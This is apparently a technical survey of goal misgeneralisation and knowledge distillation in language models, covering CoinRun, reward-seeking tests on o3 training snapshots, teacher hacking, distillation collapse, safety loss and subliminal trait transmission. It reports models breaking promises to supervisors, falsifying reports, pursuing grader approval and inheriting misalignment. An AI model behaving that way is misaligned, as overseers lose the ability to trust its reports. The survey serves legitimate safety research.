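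Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to seek them everywhere.

A success rate can hide the problem if it isn't compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the original way collected 59.13% of the randomly placed coins, only slightly more than the 55.50% collected by a baseline agent. The trained agent mostly ran into coins that happened to be in its way.

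An earlier stage can also influence which goal a later one produces. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects. Agents trained in two stages still valued features of the first object. If both training objects had the same shape, the agents came to value that shape more strongly and learned little about the second object's colour. For some pairs of goals, reversing the order of the stages changed the final preferences considerably.

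If language models behave the same way, a later stage that rewards accuracy could leave an earlier preference for confidence in place, especially while confident answers still score well. The experiment used small networks that see only images of mazes, so it is weak evidence that the effect occurs in language models, but it is a reason to test for it.

### What language models learn to pursue

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues deliberately built the failure into a 1-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it to respond to multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. After this training, the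 model acted as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, and on the same questions labelled B it fell from 40% to zero.

The model retained the information needed to answer, and training had only changed which character it played. Barzdukas and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a mixture of fixed policies whose weights training can adjust. They prove that all the weight moves to the policies with the highest reward on the training tasks, regardless of how those policies behave on other tasks. The experiment shows that performance on other prompts can collapse while the training score rises. It does not show how often this happens, because real models do not have two such clearly separated characters.

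*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, is a more natural test of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers want. The two usually coincide in training, so the researchers separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on synthetic documents stating that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. The first copy should be more honest than the second if the model follows its developers, and less honest if it follows the grader.

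They applied this to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The early snapshot broke it 40% of the time when it believed that graders reward finishing and 24% when it believed that they reward honesty. The late snapshot broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. The gap between the two conditions also widened in a second task, which was about falsifying reports.

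The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of tasks. On average, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, leadership and a fictional EU law, while the outcomes of conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. In a separate comparison of coding style, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

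To check the method, the team trained models to please a known party. The method correctly identified those that favoured graders or leadership on all four sets of tasks, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of them. The documents could also affect behaviour in ways unrelated to the grader. Both versions made the early o3 snapshot break fewer promises, perhaps because they primed it towards honesty. Comparing the copies removes some of this effect, and the team found no other explanation for the growing gap. The results apply to the tasks tested and to unfinished models.

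This failure is harder to correct than the one in CoinRun, where moving the coin reduced the reward for pursuing the wrong goal. A model that pursues the grader's approval can earn full reward however varied its training environments are, because the grader assigns the reward. Such an assistant might admit doubt whenever it expected a grader to value honesty and bluff otherwise, and an ordinary calibration test would not reveal this. A developer could adapt the contrastive test by telling one copy that graders reward confidence while users want honest doubt, telling another the reverse, and comparing how often each hedges on questions it cannot answer.

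## Distilling a teacher into a student

A policy trained with reinforcement learning may be too large or slow for everyday use, so developers often distil it into a smaller student. The teacher only approximates the intended objective, so it is another proxy. The student can lose some of the teacher's knowledge and learn its mistakes.

### The training loss

Write q for the teacher, π for the student, and y_<t for the tokens of an answer before position t. Most methods minimise

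E[(1/|y|) · Σₜ D(q(·|x, y_<t), π(·|x, y_<t))].

The average runs over prompts x and answers y, |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and D measures the distance between the two models' next-token predictions. Developers choose how much of the teacher's prediction to give the student, which distance to use for D, and who writes the answers.

The student learns most per position from the teacher's full list of token probabilities. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 70% and "Sydney" 30%, the student receives both figures. A sampled answer gives it only one name, so it would need many samples to learn that the teacher was unsure. When the student is the assistant that should admit when it is unsure, those probabilities are much of what it needs. But a developer can compute them only with access to the teacher's predictions, and comparing them is simplest when both models use the same vocabulary.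 Training on sampled text requires neither that access nor a shared vocabulary. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces training on full probabilities to 2015 and training language models on a teacher's whole answers to 2016.

With enough samples, teacher-written text trains the student towards the same target as the full probabilities. The usual imitation loss at one position, averaged over the teacher's choices of token a, is

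−Σ q(a) log π(a) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ π).

H(q) is the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change, so minimising the left-hand side also minimises the KL divergence.

When the student generates the answers, one compromise that saves computation is to look up only the teacher's probability for each token the student generated. Song and Zheng point out that this can discourage a bad token without identifying a better one. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, while the teacher gives the third a high probability. The student generates the first token, which receives a low score. The update lowers that token's logit, the number that the network converts into a probability, and raises the other two logits in proportion to their current probabilities. The second token's logit therefore rises 399 times as much as the third's, even though the teacher rates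 the third token highest.

### The direction of the KL divergence

Forward KL, KL(q ‖ π), averages over the teacher's outputs, while reverse KL, KL(π ‖ q), averages over the student's. Both are zero if the student matches the teacher exactly, but minimising them leads to different compromises when it can't.

Suppose the teacher gives three answers probabilities of 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002. The student is too limited to copy this distribution, and can only put nearly all its probability on one answer or spread it evenly across all three.

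| Student | Probabilities | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Even | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.39 | 1.44 |

Forward KL is lower for the even student, although a third of the time it gives an answer that the teacher almost never does. The near-certain student has a high forward KL because it almost never gives an answer that the teacher gives half the time. That answer alone contributes 0.499 × ln(0.499/0.01) = 1.95 nats. Reverse KL is lower for the near-certain student because it averages over the student's own answers, so an answer the student rarely gives has little weight. If one of the two good answers is an honest hedge and the other is a confident guess, a student trained with reverse KL may lose the hedge.

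It may also struggle to get the hedge back. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, compare the gradients of the two losses with respect to the logit of a token v:

forward: π(v) − q(v)

reverse: π(v) · [log(π(v)/q(v)) − KL(π ‖ q)]

For the answer that the near-certain student has dropped, the forward and reverse gradients are −0.489 and −0.045. If the student's probability for that answer had fallen to 0.0001, they would be −0.499 and −0.0009, so reverse KL would push it back up about 500 times more weakly than forward KL. The reverse gradient can also become very large when the student often generates a token to which the teacher gives almost no probability, whereas the forward gradient stays between −1 and 1.

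In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) found this narrowing in a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with reverse KL on its own answers. On competition maths, the teacher was highly uncertain (an entropy of at least 1) at 18.5% of the tokens in its answers, compared with 6.8% for the student. In a toy version with 80 options, of which the student could sample only ten, reverse KL was less stable when the teacher was unsure. The student's most likely option changed 84 times during training, compared with about 7 times when the teacher was confident.

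Their remedy keeps reverse KL throughout and adds forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. To save memory and avoid teaching the student very unlikely tokens, they compute the forward term over only the teacher's 16 most probable tokens. The chance that at least one of eight attempts solved a problem rose by 1.4 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter student, 2.4 for a 1.7-billion one and 5.1 for a 4-billion one. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points. These tests measured correct answers, so they do not show whether the students became better at expressing doubt.

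### Who writes the answers

A student trained on the teacher's answers learns to continue text that the teacher wrote. When it runs on its own, it has to continue its own text, and one slip can put it in a context that the training data doesn't cover. Suppose it slips with probability 0.001 at each of 100 tokens. If it recovers immediately, it makes 0.1 errors per answer on average. If every token after a slip is also wrong, it makes about 5. In this worst case, the expected number of errors grows with the square of the answer's length.

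On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers while the teacher predicts the next token at each position. This takes more compute, because the student generates new answers throughout training and the teacher processes each one. Developers usually pair student-written answers with reverse KL and teacher-written answers with forward KL, partly because a single sampled token then gives an unbiased estimate of that KL divergence. When the full next-token probabilities are available, either KL direction can be used with answers from either model.

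### Teacher hacking

*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies distillation's counterpart to overoptimisation. It defines teacher hacking as a run in which the student keeps moving closer to the teacher but further from the true distribution of answers. In ordinary overfitting, the student stops getting closer to the teacher on unseen prompts, whereas a student that hacks its teacher continues to do so, and a validation set built from the teacher's answers will therefore not reveal the problem.

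Nobody can measure the distance to the true distribution for a real task, so the researchers treated the output distribution of Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, as the true one and called this model the oracle. The teachers and students were smaller T5 models with 77 to 800 million parameters. Teacher and student first trained on a small set of the oracle's answers, the only time either learned from the oracle directly. The student then trained for 50 passes on the teacher's token probabilities, using a much larger set of prompts. The prompts came from real datasets for summarising news, translating English into German and following instructions.

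In the main experiment, a 250-million-parameter student learned to summarise from an 800-million-parameter teacher, using forward KL and a fixed set of teacher-generated answers. As the student approached the teacher, its distance to the oracle fell and then rose. The rise was small compared with the total distance of about 19 nats per summary. The student also moved closer to the teacher but further from the oracle on the other two tasks, and on summarisation with reverse KL or a symmetric alternative. When the same teacher was paired with a 77-million-parameter student, the distance to the teacher also rose slightly, which is ordinary overfitting. Teacher hacking did not occur when either the teacher or the student generated new answers for every training pass.

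The experiments also revealed a warning sign of teacher hacking that can be detected without an oracle. With new answers, the student's distance to the teacher on held-out prompts fell as a power of training time, which is a straight line on a log-log plot. With fixed answers, the curve bent away from that line when teacher hacking set in. A developer can watch for the bend, but its absence does not prove safety. When the researchers drew the same number of answers from half or a fifth as many prompts, the distance to the teacher hardly changed, but the distance to the oracle grew.

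Several remedies worked:

- Writing new answers during training prevented teacher hacking in every setting tested.
- Stopping after one to three passes over fixed answers kept the distance to the oracle stable.
- With a fixed number of answers, using more prompts and fewer answers per prompt helped on summaries and instructions. It made almost no difference to translation, where the sentences were short.
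- With a fixed set of prompts, two or three teacher-written answers to each were better than one.
- Having the student write 10% of the training batches stopped the distance to the oracle from rising, and 50% avoided teacher hacking completely.

### When on-policy distillation collapses

Student-written answers can also cause a much worse failure. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, explain it by treating the teacher as a reward model. Reverse KL at one position is

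KL(π ‖ q) = −E[log q(a)] − H(π),

where the average runs over the student's choices of token a. Minimising it therefore maximises the teacher's log-probability for what the student writes, plus a bonus for keeping the student's choices varied. The teacher acts as a judge of text it did not write, and a model that writes well may judge other text badly.

The researchers trained two kinds of student on maths problems and tested them on AIME, a maths competition. In the successful run, the teacher and student each had 1.5 billion parameters, and the teacher was a version of the student that had received further reinforcement learning. In the run that collapsed, the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not yet learned to answer questions.

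| Model | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the length limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful run: teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Successful run: student before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Successful run: student after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Collapsed run: teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Collapsed run: student before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Collapsed run: student after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

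The training loss converged smoothly in both runs, so the loss curve did not reveal the collapse. The cause was already visible in the untrained students' answers, which Cui and colleagues sorted by the average of log q − log π over each answer's tokens, the signal used in training. The highest-scoring answers were shorter and more often correct in the successful run, but long, repetitive and almost never correct in the other. Such long, repetitive answers were rare at first, but training made them more common.

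The teacher almost never repeats itself, but it can still score repetition highly. Once a passage has repeated several times, another repetition is the most likely continuation, even if the student started the loop. If the teacher gives the next repeated token a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.95, that token scores ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.04. A token in a real argument scores −0.51 if the teacher gives it 0.3 and the student gives it 0.5. An answer stuck in a loop can therefore have a better average score than a genuine attempt at the problem. This explanation of the scores is plausible, but the experiments did not isolate it.

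Two changes prevented lasting collapse with the same teacher. The first was to ignore every answer that hit the length limit. This left only about a tenth of the answers to learn from, but average accuracy over four sets of competition problems still rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. With two larger teachers, the gains were 0.5 and 2.6 points. The second change was to start from a student that had already learned by imitation. This student never collapsed and reached 16.4%, although part of its advantage came from starting as a better model.

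Even in the successful runs, on-policy distillation made correct answers more frequent but did not enable the student to solve new problems. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem and a manual check of the solutions, the original student solved 73 of the AIME problems. Students trained with two different teachers solved 65 and 63, and neither solved any problem that the original could not. This resembles preference training, which reweights what the reference model already does.

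### Why student-written answers help in one study and harm in another

The best-supported explanation for the difference is the student's starting point. All of Tiapkin and colleagues' students had imitated the oracle before distillation, so their answers were reasonable texts on which to query the teacher. The student that collapsed could solve almost nothing at the start, and the collapse disappeared when Cui and colleagues gave it a round of imitation first.

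The studies differ in other ways that may also matter. The T5 students wrote at most 256 tokens per answer, while the student that collapsed could write 8,192, which gave it far more chance to get stuck in a loop. The T5 students also learned from full probabilities, mostly with forward KL, while the maths students learned from the teacher's score for a single token. Neither study tested these differences one at a time. On the present evidence, student-written answers protect against overfitting a fixed dataset, but only if they are already good enough for the teacher to judge reliably.

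Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested a less extreme case by training a capable student, Qwen3-1.7B, only on its weak points. They used a 4-billion-parameter teacher and about 900 maths problems that the student got wrong at least a quarter of the time. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but accuracy on 30 competition problems did not improve. Their explanation is that once the student has made a wrong step, the teacher cannot take it back and predicts how to continue from it, so the student learns to continue its errors more convincingly.

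The evidence that training lowered the student's accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it failed to raise it. Three runs of one set-up changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 percentage points, while the untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7% across repeated tests. Yang and colleagues report that all eight of their configurations declined, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But two of the eight did not use on-policy distillation, and the five matched configurations alone give p = 0.063. The same training code raised a 0.5-billion-parameter student from 43.6% to 48.2% on easier school maths. That makes a programming error unlikely, but the student, the teacher and the difficulty all changed, so the comparison doesn't establish that the student's errors caused the earlier result.

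### Guarantees and limits for reverse KL

These experiments leave open how well any method could do. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, give a theoretical answer. A learner has N candidate students, none of which need match the teacher, and T complete answers to learn from. With probability at least 1 − δ, it should pick a student π̂ with

KL(π̂ ‖ q) ≤ C₁ · min KL(π ‖ q) + C₂ · ln(N/δ)/T.

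The KL divergence is measured over whole answers, and the minimum is over the candidate students. The first term is the unavoidable gap between the teacher and the best student, multiplied by C₁. The second is the error from limited data, which shrinks as T grows.

If the teacher's full probabilities are available, both constants can be of order B, and no method can do better in the worst case. To define B, let K be the sum of the token-level KL divergences along one answer. The theorem assumes that, for answers generated by any candidate, the average of K² is at most B times the average of K, so answers with K far above B must contribute little to the average of K. The order-B result is the same whether the teacher or the student generates the answers, which is surprising because reverse KL is an average over the student's answers.

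Whether the teacher or the student writes the answers matters more when the student sees only the teacher's probability for each token written. Teacher-written answers still give the same kind of guarantee, but under a stronger assumption that no student is vastly more likely than the teacher to write any given answer. With student-written answers, a learner may need more data by a factor that can approach the size of the vocabulary. For example, if the teacher almost always writes one particular token out of 1,000, one teacher-written answer reveals which token it is, while a student trying tokens itself would need about 500 guesses on average.

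Liu and colleagues also prove that common on-policy training losses can settle on the wrong student, even with full probabilities, because they judge one student on answers that another wrote. For example, student A might make a certain mistake once in 1,000 answers and then diverge from the teacher by 10 nats, while student B makes it every time and diverges by 5. All else being equal, A's average divergence on its own answers is 0.01 nats and B's is 5. But if B wrote all the answers so far, they all contain the mistake, so A appears to diverge by 10 nats and B by 5. Training therefore keeps B, whose new answers make the comparison misleading in the same way.

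The correction gives less weight to passages that the student being evaluated would rarely have reached. Each passage's weight is its probability under that student divided by its probability under the student that wrote it, up to a maximum of 1. The method also caps each answer's total divergence at 1, so that a few extreme answers don't dominate the result. For teacher-written answers, this cap is enough on its own. Without the cap, C₁ can grow roughly with B² instead of B.

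The algorithm for student-written answers keeps a separate weight for every candidate. This is impossible for a neural network with billions of parameters, and Liu and colleagues leave practical versions to future work. B may also grow with the length of the answers. Most importantly, the theorems concern closeness to the teacher, so a student could meet the guarantee while moving further from what people want.

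### Correcting a biased teacher

If a teacher is consistently wrong about something, a student that matches it perfectly will be wrong too, however much data it has. Correcting the error requires information from outside the teacher.

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, use the teacher to estimate the student's errors rather than to supply the answers. Their method needs some examples with true labels, but these examples may differ in kind from the new ones the student has to handle. In each round, the student makes predictions for the labelled examples, and the teacher learns to predict how far off they are. The teacher then estimates the student's errors on the new examples, and the student adjusts its predictions to reduce them.

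For example, suppose a teacher always predicts half the true value of its target. If the true value is 10, the teacher predicts 5, and a student that copies it stays at 5. With the other method, the teacher estimates the student's error instead. A student that starts at 0 has an error of 10, which the teacher estimates as 5, so the student moves to 5. The remaining error is 5, which the teacher estimates as 2.5, so the student moves to 7.5. Later rounds take it to 8.75, then 9.375, and on towards 10. The teacher is as biased as before, but the error it estimates shrinks each round, so the bias matters less.

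Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that, for a standard family of regression methods, the student trained on errors reaches the best accuracy any method could guarantee as the labelled data grows, while the student that copies the teacher keeps a constant error. Their experiments on artificial data and image classification agree with the theory. The method cannot help with a pattern the teacher misses entirely, because the teacher will also estimate the student's error on that pattern as zero. The method also requires retraining the teacher in every round, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

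Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, adapt the idea to models that write text. They assume that a program can check answers to one set of prompts, called the source, while the student has to do well on a target set for which no checks exist. Each round has four steps:

1. The teacher answers a source prompt. At a random position, the student proposes an alternative to the teacher's token.
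2. A reference model chooses between the two tokens according to its own probabilities and finishes the answer. The program then gives it a reward R between 0 and 1.
3. The algorithm keeps the result with probability e^((R − 1)/λ) and uses it to adjust a copy of the teacher.
4. The student writes answers to target prompts and trains towards the adjusted copy with reverse KL.

The third step works because the best policy reweights the reference model's answers by e^(R/λ), where R is the reward and λ sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With λ = 0.5, the algorithm keeps every fully correct answer and about 14% of those with zero reward. In the answers it keeps, the chosen token therefore follows the best policy's probabilities instead of the teacher's.

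Hu and colleagues give an example with eight yes/no questions in two groups of four. The correct answers are yes, yes, no, yes in the first group and yes, yes, no, no in the second. The teacher is right about the first three questions in each group and gives yes a slightly higher probability than no on the last. The student cannot distinguish the questions within a group, so it must use the same probability of yes for all four. The best student answers yes 62% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. A student that matches the teacher answers yes 58% and 57% of the time, so in the second group it inherits a slight preference for yes that the correct answers do not support. Adding a penalty for drifting from the reference model pulls both figures towards 50% but never produces the right pair. The new method provably converges to the best student, though the gain here is small,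 with average reward rising from about 0.519 to 0.531.

The convergence proof assumes that one adjustment to the teacher is right for both source and target prompts. If this assumption fails, the bound on the remaining error includes an extra term, 2λHδ, where H is the length of an answer in tokens and δ is the largest error in the adjusted teacher's log-probability for any token. With λ = 0.1, H = 500 and δ = 0.01, this term is 1, the whole range of the reward, so the theorem guarantees little for long answers. Hu and colleagues have not yet tested the method on language models.

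### Choosing a method

Piskorz and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on which method to use. They independently varied the direction of KL, whether the teacher or the student wrote the answers, and the learning rate. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The best average accuracy was 73% with teacher-written answers and 72% with student-written ones. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% in every combination, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and generally did well only with student-written answers. How much the students forgot depended on the learning rate. Scores on unrelated tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one.

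A sensible default is therefore forward KL on teacher-written answers, with the teacher's full probabilities and a low learning rate. The results on teacher hacking also support using many different prompts and making only a few passes over them. If only the teacher's text is available, the developer can still use ordinary imitation, and the same advice about prompts and passes is a reasonable starting point. Teacher-written answers are also the better choice when the student cannot yet do the task, because it produces few good answers to learn from.

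Student-written answers are more attractive when the student is already competent but will face harder problems than those in training. Piskorz and colleagues trained students on Countdown with three numbers and tested them with four. With either direction of KL, students trained on their own answers scored about 10 to 15 points higher than those trained on teacher-written answers. After further reinforcement learning, though, the students that had trained on teacher-written answers achieved the best final results. In a test with longer maths solutions, student-written answers with reverse KL did best, but the researchers ran each combination only once.

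Developers using on-policy distillation can reduce the risk of collapse by starting with imitation and excluding answers that hit the length limit. Full probabilities are worth the extra resources here because single-token scores may require a lot of data. The KL divergence fell in the run that collapsed and in those of Yang and colleagues, so it is not a reliable measure of success. Accuracy, answer length and repetition on held-out prompts are more informative.

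The direction of KL probably matters more for whether the assistant admits when it is unsure than for its accuracy. Reverse KL suits cases where the teacher has one clearly best answer and the student should not imitate the teacher's rare mistakes. Forward KL is more likely to preserve honest hedges, at least where the teacher is uncertain. Neither adjusts the teacher's confidence to the student's weaker knowledge. None of these experiments measured hedging, so a developer would have to test it directly.

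The strongest teacher does not always produce the best student. Song and Zheng describe experiments on distillation during pretraining in which, for a given student and amount of data, using a better teacher improved the student only up to a point, after which still better teachers made it worse. More training data for the student changed which teacher worked best. Before starting a large on-policy run, a developer can sample answers from the untrained student, score them with each candidate teacher, and check whether the highest-scoring answers are the good ones.

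## Checking what the student dropped and what it picked up

A student can match its teacher on the tasks developers test and still behave differently elsewhere. It may lose good behaviour it had before distillation, such as refusing harmful requests, or pick up behaviour from the teacher that nobody meant to pass on. These changes may not show up in the training loss or accuracy scores, so developers have to check for them.

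### Safety lost on harmless data

Student models have often had safety training before distillation. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested whether that training survives distillation on harmless data. They distilled teachers with 7 to 9 billion parameters into students with 2 or 3 billion, using a public set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. Half the training loss came from written reference answers and half from the forward KL divergence to the teacher's probabilities.

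The researchers varied the chat template, the special markers normally placed around each message to show a chat model who wrote it. Some students trained with the markers and others on the same text without them. They then tested every student with the template, as in normal use. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each student complied with on two tests, and a score for how much its answers to ordinary instructions overlapped with reference answers.

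| Student | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 26.7% | 12.2% | 19.8 |
| Distilled without template | 27.4% | 29.8% | 24.8 |
| Distilled with template | 30.9% | 39.8% | 29.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, before | 16.0% | 11.6% | 22.4 |
| Distilled without template | 19.2% | 14.3% | 23.6 |
| Distilled with template | 51.4% | 19.6% | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before | 36.3% | 17.7% | 22.5 |
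| Distilled without template | 34.9% | 17.8% | 24.0 |
| Distilled with template | 41.0% | 30.8% | 29.0 |

Distillation with the template gave the best scores on ordinary instructions and the worst on safety. Much of the damage seems to come from further training of any kind. When the team used the template to train students on the reference answers alone, with no teacher, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2% and Qwen's to 41.7%, about the same as with distillation. Llama differed on HarmBench, where its rate was 22.5% without a teacher and 39.8% with one.

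When the teacher and student saw different formats, compliance rose by at most 2.3 points in the two families tested. The large increases appeared only when the formats matched. This pattern fits an interaction between the teacher's and student's formats better than Budathoki and colleagues' conclusion that the student's format is the main cause of the damage. The comparison covers only safety, so it doesn't rule out that the students with mismatched formats learned less from their teachers.

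Leaving the template out of training is only a partial remedy. When also tested without the template, the students distilled without it complied with SORRY-Bench requests 13 to 21 percentage points more often than their starting models did. Part of the damage had therefore moved to a format the usual test does not cover. Using the template for half the examples gave Llama nearly the full gain on ordinary instructions and a HarmBench rate of 23.1%, lower than with either format alone. With the same mixture, Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate still rose to 38.9%.

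The team also computed a direction associated with refusal by subtracting a model's average internal activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. After distillation without the template, the student's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original student's, where 1 means identical. With the template, the similarity was only 0.53 to 0.75. But the Llama student with a similarity of 0.97 complied with more than twice as many HarmBench requests as it had before distillation, so an internal measure like this cannot replace a test of behaviour.

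### Copying a safer teacher

Training a student directly on a safe teacher's refusals can also make it less safe, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They trained three students to imitate the text of replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages. Six of those languages were not in the training data. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.

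| Student | Unsafe answers: before | After all replies | After simple refusals only | Maths accuracy: before | After all replies | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

The increases in unsafe answers persisted across repeated runs for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's increase was not statistically significant. Gemma's rate also rose to 19.8% when the team trained all its weights instead of a small add-on.

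Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the harm to borderline replies, in which the teacher discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. Another model classified 33% of the replies as borderline and 57% as simple refusals. A capable teacher can judge how far to take such a discussion, but the student receives only the resulting text and may learn to discuss sensitive subjects without learning where to stop. Training on simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training. However, this training set was also roughly 40% smaller, which may account for some of the improvement. The tests did not measure whether these students had begun to refuse harmless requests.

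The students got worse at maths whichever replies they learned from. This looks like ordinary forgetting, because nothing in the training data would have maintained the skill.

### Repair without the original data

Developers who download a distilled model usually cannot repeat the distillation, because they do not have the data. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) propose a repair that needs only the student, a general dataset to replace the missing one, and a small set of completion pairs, each with one good and one bad completion. Their loss is lower when the student makes the good completion likely and gives it higher odds than the bad one.

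Plain training on this loss could damage other abilities. The method therefore adds two penalties, one for changing the student's predictions on the stand-in data and one for moving its weights. The approximate solution is a single update:

θ = θ₀ − s · (G + λI)⁻¹ g.

θ₀ is the student's current weights, g is the gradient of the loss on the paired completions, and s sets the size of the step. The matrix G measures how strongly each change in the weights would alter predictions on the stand-in data, and λ keeps the step from becoming too large where G is close to zero. Suppose two weights have the same gradient and λ is 1. If G is 9 for one weight and 0 for the other, the first moves a tenth as far as the second. The repair therefore mostly changes weights that have little effect on general predictions.

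Shubham and colleagues tested this on distilled students with 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On held-out pairs about truthfulness and everyday morality, the log-odds score, where lower is better, improved by 1.6% to 8.6%. If the logarithms are natural, these improvements cut the odds of the bad completion relative to the good one by 9% to 27%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by at most 1.56% and sometimes fell.

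The method causes little loss of ability, but its benefit is modest and has so far been shown only on completions the researchers supplied, rather than on answers the students generated. The comparison also omits the teachers' scores, so it does not show how much of the original loss the repair recovers. Developers also have to know which behaviour is faulty before they collect the pairs.

### Traits carried by number sequences

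A student can also acquire a trait that appears nowhere in its training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning and demonstrate it in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They told a teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers 30,000 times.
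2. A filter removed every reply that was not a properly formatted list of numbers, which was 23% to 38% of them. The team kept 10,000 of the rest.
3. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these sequences, without the instruction about owls.
4. They asked this student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 200 times each.

The student named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. The same happened, to varying degrees, with all ten animals and trees in the experiment. Students showed no comparable shift when the numbers came from a teacher without the instruction or from one that preferred a different animal.

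More worrying traits also passed to the student. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make a model behave badly in general, and had it write numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers, such as endorsing violence, to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with below 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. A student trained instead on step-by-step solutions to school maths problems gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, although the researchers had discarded every wrong answer and every solution that an AI judge found suspicious.

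A hidden reference to owls could have slipped past the filter, but several results suggest otherwise. The replies used only 16 different characters. A model asked to identify the teacher's trait from the data did no better than chance, and putting the same data in a model's prompt instead of training on it had no effect. The strongest evidence is that the trait generally passed only between models built on the same base, whereas a readable clue about owls should have worked on any capable model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano influenced students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not those based on Qwen2.5. The one exception was that the trait passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point.

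In an earlier summary of the work, *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) concluded that filtering may be insufficient even in principle. That worry is reasonable for filters that look for meaning in the text, but a developer can still keep the trait out by changing the teacher or using a student with a different base model.

### Why a shared starting point matters

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues suggests how this can happen. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small training step on some loss L, such as one that rewards liking owls. Its weights become θ₀ + εu, where u = −∇L(θ₀). Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on input x with respect to the weights, evaluated at θ₀. The teacher's outputs on x then differ from the student's by about εJ(x)u.

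The student then takes one step to imitate those outputs on any inputs at all. With squared error, its update Δ is proportional to ε · E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)u], so, up to a positive constant, its overlap with the teacher's update is

u · Δ = ε · E[‖J(x)u‖²] ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's direction. Unless the overlap is zero, a small enough step also lowers L for the student, even if its training inputs are unrelated to L.

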